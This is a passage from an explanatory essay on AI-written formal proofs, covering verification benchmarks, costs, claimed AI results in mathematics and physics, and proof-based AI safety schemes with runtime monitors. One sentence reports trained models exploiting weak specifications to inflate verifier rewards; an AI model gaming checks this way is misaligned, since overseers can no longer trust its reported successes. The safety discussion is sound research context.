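  | succ k ih =>
    rw [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

The assumption `ih` plays the same role as the loop invariant. It states the formula for k, and the proof has to extend it to k + 1. The `rw` line lists the facts to use, in order, and Mathlib's `ring` tactic finishes the algebra.

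Solvers save a lot of work on routine claims, but they can handle fewer kinds of mathematics. They are also unpredictable, because a small change elsewhere in a file can cause a claim that passed before to time out. Dafny users also have to trust the solver, which is a far larger program than Lean's kernel.

### How often AI succeeds

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests vericoding, in which an AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, 10,868 passed quality checks and were used to test models. On most tasks, models had five attempts and saw the errors from the previous attempt. At least one model solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

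Part of the gap between the languages comes from differences in their tasks. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks in the test, 4,006 come from a source with no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of these require several functions that work together.

The best results of 2026 mostly come from other sets of tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) used part of the vericoding benchmark. Breen and colleagues translated contest problems into Dafny, and *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set for Verus.

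| Tasks | What the AI had to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark (Yao) | Program and proof | 95.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| 250 contest problems in Dafny (Breen and colleagues) | Program and proof | 56.4% (AxDafny) |
| 782 existing Dafny programs (Breen and colleagues) | Missing invariants and assertions | 92.7% (AxDafny) |
| 1,006 contest problems in Verus (Xie and colleagues) | Proof only | 13.8% (GPT-5.5) |
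| The same 1,006 problems | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |

Yao's 95% shouldn't be compared directly with the 27% from 2025, because Yao left out the sources whose specifications were translated automatically from ordinary language or Python, or came partly from code on GitHub. Of the 423 remaining tasks, the nine models from 2025 had together solved about 31%. Reaching 95% with a single model is still a very large improvement, though GPT-5.4 was allowed up to 50 calls per task.

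Much of the gain came from using the model better. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks with the original method and with reasoning switched off, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved the year before. When Yao turned reasoning on and let the model search Mathlib and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls.

Xie and colleagues report much lower results on problems that need longer proofs, with as many as 157 loop invariants in one reference solution. Verification remains harder than writing the code on these tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct ordinary program for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%.

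The 92.7% result for existing Dafny programs is a smaller advance than it seems. Breen and colleagues give 86.2% as the best earlier result, but Bursuc and colleagues had reported 96% for Dafny verification in 2025, perhaps under different rules.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models with the Dafny verifier's verdicts as rewards, and their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the rise came from models exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

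### Larger programs

Most benchmark tasks require a single function, but Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms, mainly from graph theory, in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. The largest file verifies an algorithm that tests whether a network stays connected when any two of its nodes are removed. It has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas, and it passed verification 14 days after the specification was first saved. The team knows of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm. They started from published algorithms, and a person supervised the work and sometimes changed its direction.

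They also found that a proof can fail as a whole even when each of its parts passes. Dafny normally sends the solver many claims at once, along with every definition in view, which can overwhelm the solver. The main procedure of one graph algorithm still had 36 time-outs after a partial fix. They disappeared when the procedure contained only code and calls to lemmas, with every other definition hidden from the solver. These failures come from the solver's limits, not from a flaw in the logic, but they make large proofs harder to build than the success rates on small tasks suggest.

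Tan turned the effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, into a test of AI at the scale of a whole software project. The AI has to prove claims that depend on many other parts of the project. Tan describes the early results as weak.

An engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, spent part of 2025 using Claude Code to formalise an old research paper about concurrent programs in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude got about halfway through the plan and produced 2,535 lines of Lean, which the engineer thinks would have been faster to write by hand. Claude could fix most of its mistakes with a little help, but Lean did not flag a few conceptual errors. Claude wrote these errors into its comments and relied on them later, and the resulting problems took a long time to fix. This is one person's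 impression of a model that is now more than a year old, and the Dafny project suggests that newer models do much better.

Verified software is already in commercial use, though most of it is the work of human experts. Microsoft and Amazon use Verus, according to Tan. Amazon also maintains Cedar, a language for writing access rules, which companies such as Cloudflare and MongoDB use. Cedar has a formal specification in Lean, but customers run a Rust program that its engineers test against this specification and have not proved to match it. Klaus and colleagues have also applied specialised provers to production code, in proofs about commercial cryptographic software.

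### A hardware case

Chip makers have a strong reason to use proofs, because they can't easily correct a circuit after selling it. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Five entries were missing from a table in the chip, and the error affected so few pairs of numbers that Intel's tests had missed it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. AMD worked with the developers of the proof software ACL2 to prove that the core of the division routine in its rival K5 processor rounds every result correctly.

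A simpler circuit shows how such a proof works. A full adder takes three bits, each 0 or 1, and returns their sum as two bits:

```lean
theorem adder (a b c : Bool) :
    ((a != b) != c).toNat + 2 * ((a && b) || (c && (a != b))).toNat
      = a.toNat + b.toNat + c.toNat := by
  cases a <;> cases b <;> cases c <;> rfl
```

The expression before the plus sign is the sum bit, and the one after the 2 is the carry bit. Lean checks all eight input combinations. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. But it can consist of 64 full adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next, so induction on the number of bits extends the theorem about one adder to every case.

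### What the proof leaves out

These proofs are about a mathematical model of a machine. If a stray particle flips a bit of `s` while `Sum` is running, the invariant becomes false and the result will be wrong, although the proof is still valid. Engineers protect against such faults in other ways, such as memory that detects and corrects errors.

A side channel is a way for information to leak through something the specification doesn't cover, such as time or power use. A password check might compare characters one at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It gives the right answer for every password, but takes slightly longer when more of the initial characters are right. An attacker who measures these differences can guess the password one character at a time. A proof can rule out this attack only if the specification covers timing and the model of the processor represents it accurately.

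Verified programs can also be too slow to use. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs for easy and medium contest problems on the original contest tests. Of these, 38 passed and the rest ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, and Dafny's translation into Python slowed the programs further.

Other failures come from wrong assumptions about what surrounds the verified code. Dafny checks that verified code only calls `Sum` with an n of at least zero. After translation into Python, ordinary code can call it with −3, and the method returns 0, although the formula in the postcondition gives 3.

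The original proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. Further proofs can remove some of these assumptions. According to the blog microkerneldude, a later proof connects seL4's C code to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still tests performance and the parts that remain unproved.

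### The cost of proof and the cost of testing

Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel built by their method would take eight person-years, including the proof. Developing seL4 without any special assurance would have taken four person-years, according to a standard formula. The researchers also cite a rule of thumb that a strict form of security certification costs $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and offered a weaker guarantee. So even before AI, proof could compete on cost with the most demanding alternatives, but it was too expensive for ordinary software.

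AI could remove most of that effort. If it had written seL4's proof, people would still have spent 2.2 person-years on the design and code and about four months on the specification, roughly a tenth of the total. This estimate is optimistic, because work on the proof also improved the specification. Proving that the intermediate version matched the specification led to about 500 changes in the two, and about half of these related to errors in the algorithms or design. Even if an AI finds such errors, somebody has to decide what the kernel should do instead.

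AI proofs are already cheap for small tasks. Yao's run with ten calls per task cost about $65 at list prices and solved 255 tasks, or about 26 cents per solved task. Costs for large proofs are less certain. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours, but that is elapsed time and doesn't account for the cost of computing. One of Cook's readers guesses that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, which would make it about ten times cheaper than human work, rather than thousands of times cheaper.

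Developers also have to update proofs when the software changes. They can usually rerun most of their old tests, but a proof may need new invariants. Adding one simple request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. Adding interrupts and a fuller system of memory management took several person-months of design and programming, and one and a half to two person-years of proof. The seL4 team has nevertheless kept the proof up to date, and had done so for almost a decade when Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described the work. Most commercial software changes far more often than a kernel, so the cost of repairing proofs will matter more to many companies than the cost of the original proof.

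## How far faster proofs speed up science and engineering

A proof in software verification is useful immediately, but in most of science and engineering it is only one step towards something people can use. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's results on open problems in September 2026, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that AI's growing skill in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The size of that effect depends on how much of the work is mathematics and what people must do with a theorem before they can use it.

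### From a theorem to an aircraft wing

Suppose a company wants to design a wing with less drag. A new theorem could contribute to the finished wing through seven steps:

1. Pose the problem: engineers and mathematicians agree on a question, such as how large the error of a simulation method can be.
2. Prove: a mathematician or a prover establishes a limit on the error.
3. Understand: other people work out why the limit holds and whether it covers their own case.
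4. Model: engineers choose equations for the air around the wing, including a simplified description of turbulence.
5. Compute: a computer solves the equations approximately for many possible shapes.
6. Experiment: wind-tunnel and flight tests show whether a real wing behaves as calculated.
7. Build: the company manufactures the wing and gets a regulator to approve it.

A prover directly speeds up only the proving. AI that also writes simulation code or plans wind-tunnel tests needs other skills. Engineers often skip the proof and use a method that has worked in many tests, and then a faster prover doesn't help them.

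Posing a problem can be harder than solving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true and straightforward to prove as soon as he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) points out that when people from other fields ask mathematicians a question, it is usually not the one whose answer would help them most. Applied mathematics therefore often requires long collaboration between people with different expertise, and a machine that only answers the question it receives doesn't replace that.

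### The limit on the overall speed-up

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into mathematics, and suppose AI makes this part s times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the mathematics now takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f. The project as a whole becomes faster by this factor:

```
1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)
```

Faster proofs shorten only the part of a project spent on mathematics. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If mathematics takes 10% of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a ten-year project takes nine years. If mathematics takes half the time and becomes 100 times faster, the factor is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Even instantaneous mathematics would raise this factor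 only to 2.

These shares are examples, and the true share varies widely by field. Mathematics takes nearly all the time in number theory but hardly any in a clinical trial, where doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes people will keep doing the same work, so it leaves out gains from new work that faster proofs would make practical. Most software companies don't prove their programs correct. For them f is close to zero, so the formula predicts that faster proofs will gain them almost nothing. But if proofs took much less time and effort, some of these companies would start to verify their code and would have fewer security holes. An engineering firm might similarly ask for a proven safety limit on each of a thousand designs, which nobody would attempt today.

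Proofs that are quick to produce can also create extra work. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025), who advises the organisation that develops Lean, imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He says he would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the faulty one and might still miss the error. He would much prefer an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. Suppose that people have to spend 20% of the original project's time on the AI's output. Adding this to the formula in the example with f = 0.5 and s = 100 gives 1/0.705, so the speed-up falls from 1.98 to 1.42.

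Formal proofs would remove most of this checking, but people would still have to work out how to use the results.

### Discovery rates up to August 2026

In its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked for signs of faster progress in public records of discoveries in security flaws, mathematics and improvements to algorithms. It counted all discoveries, whether or not AI made them, and treated January 2026 as the point after which an effect of AI might show.

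The increase was sharpest for security flaws. The table gives the number of these flaws that four software makers disclosed. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Number in 2026 credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 |
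| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 |

AI therefore explains much of the rise for cURL and OpenSSL, but explicit credits to AI explain little of it for Firefox and Microsoft. The number of the most serious flaws generally rose less than the number of minor ones. One security company counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have used in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so this could still change.

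METR thinks mathematics has probably sped up too, but finds this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this doesn't show that people are discovering more. Older lists of open problems are a better guide, though they change slowly. AI helped to solve three problems from five such lists in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR found no AI solutions to the 78 computational geometry problems on another of the lists, and no increase in the pace at which they are being solved.

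Improvements to algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven series, including these:

- Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.
- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, none of them credited to AI.
- In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that contest.

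These series are the closest of METR's three groups to ordinary engineering, and a computer can score nearly all of them, so AI should do well on them. METR calls the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known result for every optimisation problem they tried.

METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI for finding security flaws than on AI for improving algorithms, that AI may be worse at improving algorithms, or that companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Gurobi had also not yet published a release for 2026. The note predates OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so it now understates the record in mathematics. It is still the broadest check on whether individual AI successes add up to faster discovery, and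 by August they clearly did so only for security flaws.

### Where specialised AI has helped

The best-known specialised AI system in science, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the backbone's position, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists now use these predictions routinely, though they still do experiments where the details matter.

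AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without proving anything. It learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades, and few sciences have such an archive. It also speeds up only one part of drug development, because a company that knows a protein's shape still has to find a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in patients.

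AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, improves computer programs. A general language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. By the formula above, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but both savings are DeepMind's own figures.

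DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. The plasma is too hot to touch the walls, so magnetic coils hold it in place. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how the network was trained in a simulator and then controlled all 19 coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne. The network produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

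Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved the accuracy of the plasma shapes by up to 65% over the earlier version and made training at least three times faster (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023). In October 2025, DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction. The method speeds up controller design, but fusion power also needs materials, magnets and a working plant.

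AlphaFold learned from measurements, AlphaEvolve from automatic tests and the plasma controller from a simulator, and none of the three depends on formal proofs. They support the view that AI advances fastest where feedback is easy to get, but they are weak evidence that an AI that only proved theorems would have achieved as much.

### Fast algorithms that nobody can use

Matrix multiplication is a good test of what a theorem about algorithms can do for engineers, because computers do so much of it in AI, graphics and simulation. The school method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers with n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply his method to large matrices by splitting each into four blocks, then splitting each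 block again. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can be split ten times, so multiplying them takes 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

Strassen's method needs about n^2.807 multiplications to multiply two n × n matrices. The letter ω stands for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had shown that ω is at most about 2.371, and it is at least 2 because any method has to write down n² entries. According to METR's note, the six improvements after 2010 lowered the upper limit by only 0.0024 in total.

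In early October 2026, a manuscript from OpenAI lowered the upper limit to 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large as those six combined. On November 24, OpenAI claimed in another manuscript that no method can do better. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports the claim that any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least ½ · n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even with unlimited additions and subtractions. The proof uses a different task, checking several lists for repeated elements. If the exponent of matrix multiplication were below 9/4, the circuits for the list task could be made smaller than the minimum size other mathematicians had already proved.

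If both results are correct, ω is exactly 9/4, rather than the 2 that many had hoped for. iXBT reports that OpenAI's Lean code for the lower bound covers only circuits without division, a narrower claim than the paper's. It also reports that nobody had announced an independent review at the time of publication.

Neither result makes computers faster. An exponent describes how the cost grows as matrices get larger, but leaves out the constant in front. Suppose a method with the exponent 2.25 needs 1,000,000 · n^2.25 multiplications, where the million is an invented figure. It beats the school method only under this condition:

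```
1,000,000 · n^2.25  <  n³
         1,000,000  <  n^0.75
       100,000,000  <  n
```

A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and takes up 80 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the supposedly faster method would need about 5,500 times as many multiplications as the school method. The methods that held earlier records have such large constants that they beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices, according to Quanta Magazine (2022).

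How fast a method runs also depends on memory access, parallel processing and hardware design, as IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out. A processor may spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them, so a method with fewer multiplications can still be slower. Engineers gain more from improvements at the problem sizes they use, such as AlphaEvolve's routine for Gemini.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on October 26. The hypothesis states that no algorithm can solve a certain logical problem faster than a given limit. Many results in computational biology and database management assume it. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI said the disproof "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers could perform tasks in these fields. That gives researchers a reason to look for faster algorithms, though any they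 find may not be practical.

### Two results in physics

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day, in the same way as before OpenAI's proof. They compute approximate solutions on a finite grid, where no speed becomes infinite, and compare them with experiments. The equations themselves are an approximation, because they treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. The version in the Millennium problem also assumes that the fluid can't be compressed, which becomes inaccurate as the speed approaches that of sound. A proof that the speed can grow without limit therefore shows where the equations fail to describe real fluids, not that water in a pipe will behave strangely.

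The methods behind such a proof could matter more than the theorem. Buckmaster says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into the equations would probably give people new tools for understanding complicated flows. This could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but people would have to understand the proof first.

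OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, also announced on October 26, concerns equations that physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. The equations' predictions match experiments very accurately, but mathematicians still want a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that one can define it exactly, without approximations or contradictions. OpenAI claims to have proved only this part. The Millennium problem also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, which means that it predicts no massless particles.

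OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who compared its Lean version with the original problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they announced on November 10 that they were satisfied, though they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that OpenAI has solved even the existence part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. An argument for weak existence guarantees at least one limit, but there may be several, and it reveals little about them. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … never settles on one value, but a mathematician can select numbers from it that do, such as all the zeros or all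 the ones. Woit says OpenAI's proof uses this kind of argument for Yang–Mills theory.

According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proves neither a unique limit nor a mass gap. This fits Woit's description. But Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official problem description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the result. Whether the proof meets the prize's conditions is therefore still in dispute, even though Lean has checked it.

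On either reading, the proof has little practical effect. Witten told Mint that it is a "very important milestone" but is unlikely to change how physicists work. He expects more from a proof of the mass gap, which might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but he guesses that such a proof is far off. Physicists face a different obstacle in quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand says in the Head Topics report that the Yang–Mills problem had a known theory and a clearly stated goal, whereas in quantum gravity people still have to choose the right physical principles. His colleague Kevin Goldstein considers experiments the biggest obstacle, because the necessary energies are so hard to reach.

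A modest calculation can be more useful to physicists than a proof of something they already assume. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes a formula the model proposed for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The formula shows that a type of interaction many physicists had thought impossible can occur under specific conditions. Another OpenAI model proved the formula, and the human authors verified it.

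### When nobody understands the proof

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text and the names. The signatories argue that famous problems were valuable because solving one used to require new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until students could learn them from a textbook, and some became tools that everyone uses. If AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark, they get the answer without the rest of this process. The signatories warn that mass-producing "true/false" answers could destroy "fertile ground", but accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding.

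James Maynard of Oxford, one of the signatories, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

Cohn goes further and argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He compares such papers with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Cohn says that even if Mochizuki is right, his work has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to follow it.

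Some uses of a proof don't require understanding it. A company that runs a verified compiler never has to read the proof, and an engineer can apply a proven limit on an error without knowing why it holds. But anyone who wants to adapt an idea to a different problem has to understand it. Buckmaster's hope for better models of turbulence depends on adapting ideas in this way, which is probably also how pure mathematics has mostly helped science.

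More than 7,000 people had signed the statement by September 18, but some mathematicians disagree with it. In a reply included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Humans took several decades to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work through AI proofs in a similar way.

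AI might also help explain its own proofs. Cohn finds that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. But according to Woit, within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code for Yang–Mills theory, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of it. No one knows yet whether people can learn much from these explanations. If they can, AI would speed up understanding as well as proving, and the formula's limit would be less severe.

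### Secrecy and credit

People can't start to understand a proof until its owner releases it. The committee initially kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof secret, saying it wanted to check the claim before distributing it. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so outsiders couldn't challenge it for a month. The committee then released the documents because of the controversy. They include claims about other theories, and Woit says the committee's assessments of these are still highly incomplete. He dismisses one theory, which OpenAI describes as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because it lacks the Higgs field.

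Disputes over credit may also make mathematicians less willing to share their ideas. Cohn explains that mathematicians publish lists of open problems to invite others to solve them, and that they expect whoever solves one to help everyone else understand the solution. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered to make him an author of its Navier–Stokes paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic. He also says he had to publish his preliminary results before they were well written because OpenAI decided to rush out an answer. If a company with thousands of agents can finish a project as soon as it hears a rumour, researchers have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

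On September 21, OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and publishing new results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, is a member. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on the pace of its mathematical work, which the statement criticises. The group has still taken positions inconvenient for OpenAI. It called for the immediate release of the details of the Yang–Mills work, according to Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), but the full proof came out only weeks later.

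The number of people who can understand new mathematics may also shrink. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Elisabeth Bumiller reports that Tao worries young mathematicians may lose years of work when AI solves the problems they are working on. Tao and others want universities to train mathematicians differently, with more oral exams and more use of AI to find new patterns. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" before young researchers had time to adapt.

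### Mathematicians who gain from the tools

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Klowden, an art scholar, and Tao, a mathematician, report that they both benefit from several AI tools in their daily work. They argue that people should develop such tools further, provided the tools serve human needs and extend human understanding. They also warn that AI makes it possible to prove a theorem without the reasoning people needed to discover and understand it.

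Formal proofs can help mathematicians in fields such as analytic number theory, where Kontorovich works. Arguments in this field run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, each of which holds only for a certain range of values. One wrong minus sign can invalidate the whole result. Kontorovich wants software that checks all of this for him, as a computer algebra program already checks his calculations. When he wrote in September 2025, Lean's library lacked the definitions needed even to state most of the theorems that interest him, and he hoped that AI would add them. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis suggest that AI can now write formal mathematics on the scale he needs.

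A result that people can follow also gives others new research to do. Cohn had tried for years to solve a sphere-packing problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it, and he found that her proof opened up new lines of research he could contribute to. An AI proof can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May has already inspired further work in both fields.

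Access to these tools is unequal. NPR estimates that, at the list price of OpenAI's best public model, the Navier–Stokes search would have cost $6 million to $10 million, far more than most mathematicians can spend on a problem. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi asks in The Indian Express whether ordinary academics will be able to use comparable systems. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model.

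## Using proofs to make AI systems safer

People hope to use proofs to make AI systems safer in two ways. Engineers might prove that a system's actions will stay within stated limits. Researchers might use provers to speed up theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In both cases, someone first has to describe the world, or what people want, precisely enough to state a theorem about it.

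### Proofs about what an AI may do

Even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building on this with proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Powerful hardware would not run any code without such a proof. The design software, the graphics processors and the DNA synthesiser would then each block an attempt to make a virus with AI.

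Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed systems would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a skill, and AI would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. They admit that by the time an AI can write down all its own skills, it might already be as capable as a person, and that this could be too late. They therefore also suggest having a second AI examine the trained network.

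"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only proof can guarantee safety. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a strong enough adversary may find it. This reasoning holds for a mathematical description of a computer. But the shortest proof may be too long to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that the computer is unsafe. An adversary can also attack the physical machine in ways that the description leaves out.

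Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, present a broader scheme that also works with a neural network nobody understands. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It provides a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

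### A temperature controller

Suppose an AI controls a vaccine store that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Once a minute, it changes the temperature T by u degrees. Everything outside its control, such as the weather or an open door, changes the temperature by a further w degrees. For simplicity, all values are whole numbers.

```
World model:           next T = T + u + w,   with −1 ≤ w ≤ 1
Safety specification:  2 ≤ next T ≤ 8
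Verifier:              accept u only if 3 ≤ T + u ≤ 7
```

The proof that the verifier's check is sufficient is short:

```lean
theorem safe_step (T u w : Int)
    (check : 3 ≤ T + u ∧ T + u ≤ 7)
    (model : -1 ≤ w ∧ w ≤ 1) :
    2 ≤ T + u + w ∧ T + u + w ≤ 8 := by
  omega
```

The world model doesn't state how likely each value of w is, so the theorem has to cover all of them. The theorem makes no assumptions about the AI, so it holds even if the AI is trying to spoil the vaccines. If the verifier rejects the AI's choice, a simple backup controller sets u to 5 − T, which always passes the check. This takes at most three degrees of heating or cooling from any permitted temperature, so the store needs equipment that can deliver that much within a minute.

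If someone props the door open and w rises to 4, a store that should have been at about 6 °C reaches 10 °C. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about w is not. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof meets its specification for n steps with at least this probability:

```
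(1 − ε)^n
```

If ε is one in a million, the store has at least a 99.86% chance of staying safe for a day (1,440 steps). For a year (525,600 steps), the guaranteed minimum falls to about 59%. The proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a runtime monitor that switches to the backup if what happens differs from what the world model predicts. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. Even the backup can't cope with w = 4, which would take the store to 9 °C, so the monitor should also call a person. All of this relies on the thermometer. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors in case an attacker has tampered with one.

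### ARIA's programme

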